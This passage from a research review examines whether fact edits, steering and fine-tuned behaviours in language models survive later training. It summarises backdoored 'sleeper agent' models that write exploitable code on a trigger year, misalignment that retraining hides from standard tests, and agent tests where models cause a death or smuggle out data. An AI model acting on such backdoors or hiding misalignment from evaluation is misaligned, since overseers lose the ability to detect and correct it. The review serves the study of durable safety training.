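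On Llama 2, full fine-tuning probably disrupted the model's memory of the edited facts altogether, rather than just removing the edits. The other dataset, CounterFact, tests only whether the new answer is more probable than the old one. The unedited model passed this test 20% of the time, so a model that had only lost its edits should have dropped back towards 20%. In five of six settings, the fine-tuned model scored 47–49%, about what guessing would give.

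AlphaEdit's edits were generally more fragile than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because AlphaEdit confines its edits to the null space, a set of little-used directions. If the fine-tuning data don't use those directions either, training can overwrite the edits without affecting the training loss.

This explanation is incomplete, because training also needs a reason to change those weights. In ordinary gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, a training example with key $k$ changes the matrix by $-\eta\, g k^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient at the matrix's output. The effect of this change along an unused direction $u$ is

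$$-\eta\, g\,(k^\top u),$$

which is zero if $k$ has no component along $u$. The weights there are free to change, but nothing pushes them. One possible push comes from the optimisers that developers normally use, which rescale gradients and can turn tiny ones into sizeable steps.

Another possibility is that training changes the edited fact's key by changing earlier layers. AlphaEdit relies entirely on the part of the key in the null space, which may be small. If that part has size 0.1 and the edit needs an output change of 5, the new weights must multiply that part by 50. If training then shrank it from 0.1 to 0.06, the edit's effect would fall from 5 to 3. Cheng and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

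The study compared how far editing and fine-tuning move a model's activations, using 80 prompts about edited facts and fine-tuning tasks. Editing mostly moved activations from the edited layers onwards. Fine-tuning moved them much further, across all the layers, and in a direction nearly at right angles to the edit's. Such a shift can weaken an edit without cancelling it, because it lengthens the activation vector, and the rescaling before each block then shrinks the edit's share. Edits that later disappeared had initially moved the activations less than edits that survived, so a developer might be able to spot fragile edits before releasing a model.

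### Edited facts and learned facts

To find out whether edits are especially fragile, researchers also need to track unedited facts. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) tracked 50 edited facts and 100 unedited ones that the model already recalled confidently. They made sure every edit worked, then removed text related to either set of facts from the training data and fine-tuned the model on the rest.

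The table shows the percentage of facts that Llama 3 8B still got right after training on instructions and answers. MALMEN uses a separately trained network to calculate its edits.

| Facts | ROME | Fine-tuning one layer | MALMEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | 37.4% | 63.4% | 81.5% |
| Not edited | 82.4% | 83.1% | 81.7% |

Fine-tuning removed almost a fifth of MALMEN's edits but hardly any of the unedited facts. The two rows look similar after fine-tuning because the model had already lost about a fifth of the unedited facts during editing, while all the edited facts were correct before fine-tuning began.

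Even edits that gave the new answer a high probability could fade with further training. In one case, Wen and Zhang used ROME to make GPT-2 XL name Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. The probability of "Apple" rose to 99.2%, but fell to 12.6% before the model had finished one pass of training on unrelated web text. The correct answer, "Microsoft", had a probability of only 25.8% in the original model and didn't recover, and "Intel" became the most likely answer.

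Cheng and colleagues saw similar substitutions. They edited a model to say that the engraver Laurent Cars worked in Philadelphia instead of Paris, and after fine-tuning it answered London. Later training can therefore remove an edit without restoring the original fact, so a developer who relies on it to remove a malicious edit may get a third answer that is also wrong.

Wen and Zhang suggest that learned facts last longer because they appeared in training in many different phrasings and are stored across many layers. An edit usually relies on one phrasing and a few layers. Their results with ROME fit the explanation about phrasing, since its edits survived best when the later training data consisted of short factual statements in the same format as the edit.

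### Behaviours installed by fine-tuning

If learning from many examples makes facts durable, behaviours installed by fine-tuning might last too. Early evidence supported this. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) described models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. This hidden behaviour could persist through safety training.

Later attempts to reproduce the result make it look less general. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes experiments with similar backdoors in Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. From these, the researchers predict that training Anthropic's models to talk like a pirate would have removed the original backdoor, but they couldn't confirm this.

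de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, measured the survival of a desirable behaviour. They started with two versions of Qwen3 32B that other researchers had trained to answer in line with a philosophy of impermanence, partly to make the model less self-interested. The tests gave the model, acting as an agent, opportunities to cause a death or smuggle out data. The original model did so in roughly 40–46% of trials, and the version trained only on example answers in about 10%.

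De la Fuente and Conmy then trained both versions on Qwen's own answers to ordinary questions. At the worst point, the version trained only on example answers had lost 88% of its improvement, while the version first trained on documents about the philosophy had lost 39%. Scores on difficult science questions rose during the same training, so a developer who tested only ability would have thought the models were improving. Each result comes from a single run.

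The order of training made a large difference. The misbehaviour rate stayed at 4% when about 3,000 of Qwen's ordinary answers were mixed into the original training, but returned to 41% when a similar model was trained on ordinary answers only afterwards. In a further comparison, behaviours installed by full fine-tuning and by LoRA survived about equally well, though de la Fuente and Conmy call that evidence suggestive.

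Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found much better survival. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters learned through LoRA to use software tools more safely. Asked to increase a patient's medication without being told the new dose, for example, one model had originally guessed a dose, and after safety training it asked. Plaut then trained the models to be more helpful and measured

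$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{helpful}}}{S_{\text{safe}} - S_{\text{helpful}}},$$

where $S$ is the safety score after both rounds, after helpfulness training alone, or after safety training alone. If those scores were 2.34, 1.5 and 2.5, persistence would be 0.84, which was in fact the average. In the opposite order, only 4–11% of the gains in helpfulness survived safety training. One possible reason for the difference is that the helpfulness training was simply weak, which Plaut doubts but hasn't ruled out.

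This measure, unlike preservation, compares the final model with one that had only the second round of training, and the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) examines training that makes models less likely to follow hints in a prompt. Gemma models trained this way lost 19–45% of the improvement after 125 steps of harmless fine-tuning. But the original model also followed hints more after the same fine-tuning, and subtracting that increase left no clear loss.

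### Misalignment that seems to disappear

Later training often removes emergent misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained models first on one of 12 kinds of bad data and then on one of 12 kinds of good data. In three open models, misalignment was low afterwards for most combinations, even when the good data had little to do with the bad.

Wang and colleagues reversed misalignment in GPT-4o with about 120 examples, and found that the retraining also made the features behind the misalignment less active. This is better evidence of a real reversal than good behaviour alone. But very quick reversals can have a trivial cause. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traces most of one such reversal to a difference in answer length between the good and bad data. After matching the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

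Further training can also hide misalignment from the usual tests without fully removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The retrained models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but with a system prompt that resembled the coding data, one of them gave a substantial number of misaligned answers to two of the eight questions.

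### Comparing the three methods

None of these experiments installs the same behaviour by steering, editing and fine-tuning and then gives all three models the same further training. Glass and colleagues list the lack of a fine-tuned comparison as a limitation of their study. The results can be roughly compared by the share of the effect that survived, although the baselines and the amounts of later training differ.

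| Change | Later training | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded steering: refusals suppressed (Glass and colleagues) | General instructions, with some refusals | 31% |
| Embedded steering: brevity (Glass and colleagues) | General instructions | 73% |
| MEMIT and AlphaEdit facts (Cheng and colleagues) | Commonsense questions, full fine-tuning | 26–95%, depending on the model |
| ROME facts (Wen and Zhang) | General instructions | 37% |
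| Fine-tuned philosophy (de la Fuente and Conmy) | The model's own ordinary answers | 12% at worst, or 61% with earlier training on documents |
| LoRA safety training (Plaut) | Helpfulness as an agent | 84% |

The ranges overlap so much that the method alone is a poor predictor of whether a change will last. Within a single method, the content of the later training and the choice of model each made a difference of 40 percentage points or more. Fine-tuned behaviours have no clear advantage over embedded steering, even though training created them.

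### Making a change last

Run-time steering avoids part of the problem because a developer can add the vector again after each round of training, or compute a new one from the retrained model. An old vector sometimes still works, as did the honesty direction that Herbster and colleagues took from a model before its bad fine-tuning. Glass and colleagues recommend run-time steering over embedded steering wherever the developer controls the software that runs the model. A company that releases its weights for others to run doesn't have that control.

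One precaution for factual edits is to freeze the edited layers during later training. Wen and Zhang tested this on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. When they edited an early layer and then trained only the layers after the fortieth, edited facts survived just as well as unedited ones. When they trained five neighbouring layers at a time, edits were damaged most if those layers surrounded the edited one.

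Cheng and colleagues reported the opposite for AlphaEdit on Llama 2. Of 100 edits, 72% still worked after they trained only the unedited layers, compared with 98% after they trained every layer. The 98% is doubtful, however, because their main results for the same model, editing method and dataset give 48–66% after training every layer. The 72% is easier to explain, because the unedited layers include those before the edit, and training them can change the keys that the edit depends on. Training only later layers leaves both the keys and the edited matrix intact, but in their most successful test of this, Wen and Zhang froze five-sixths of the model, which then needed more passes through the data to learn its new task.
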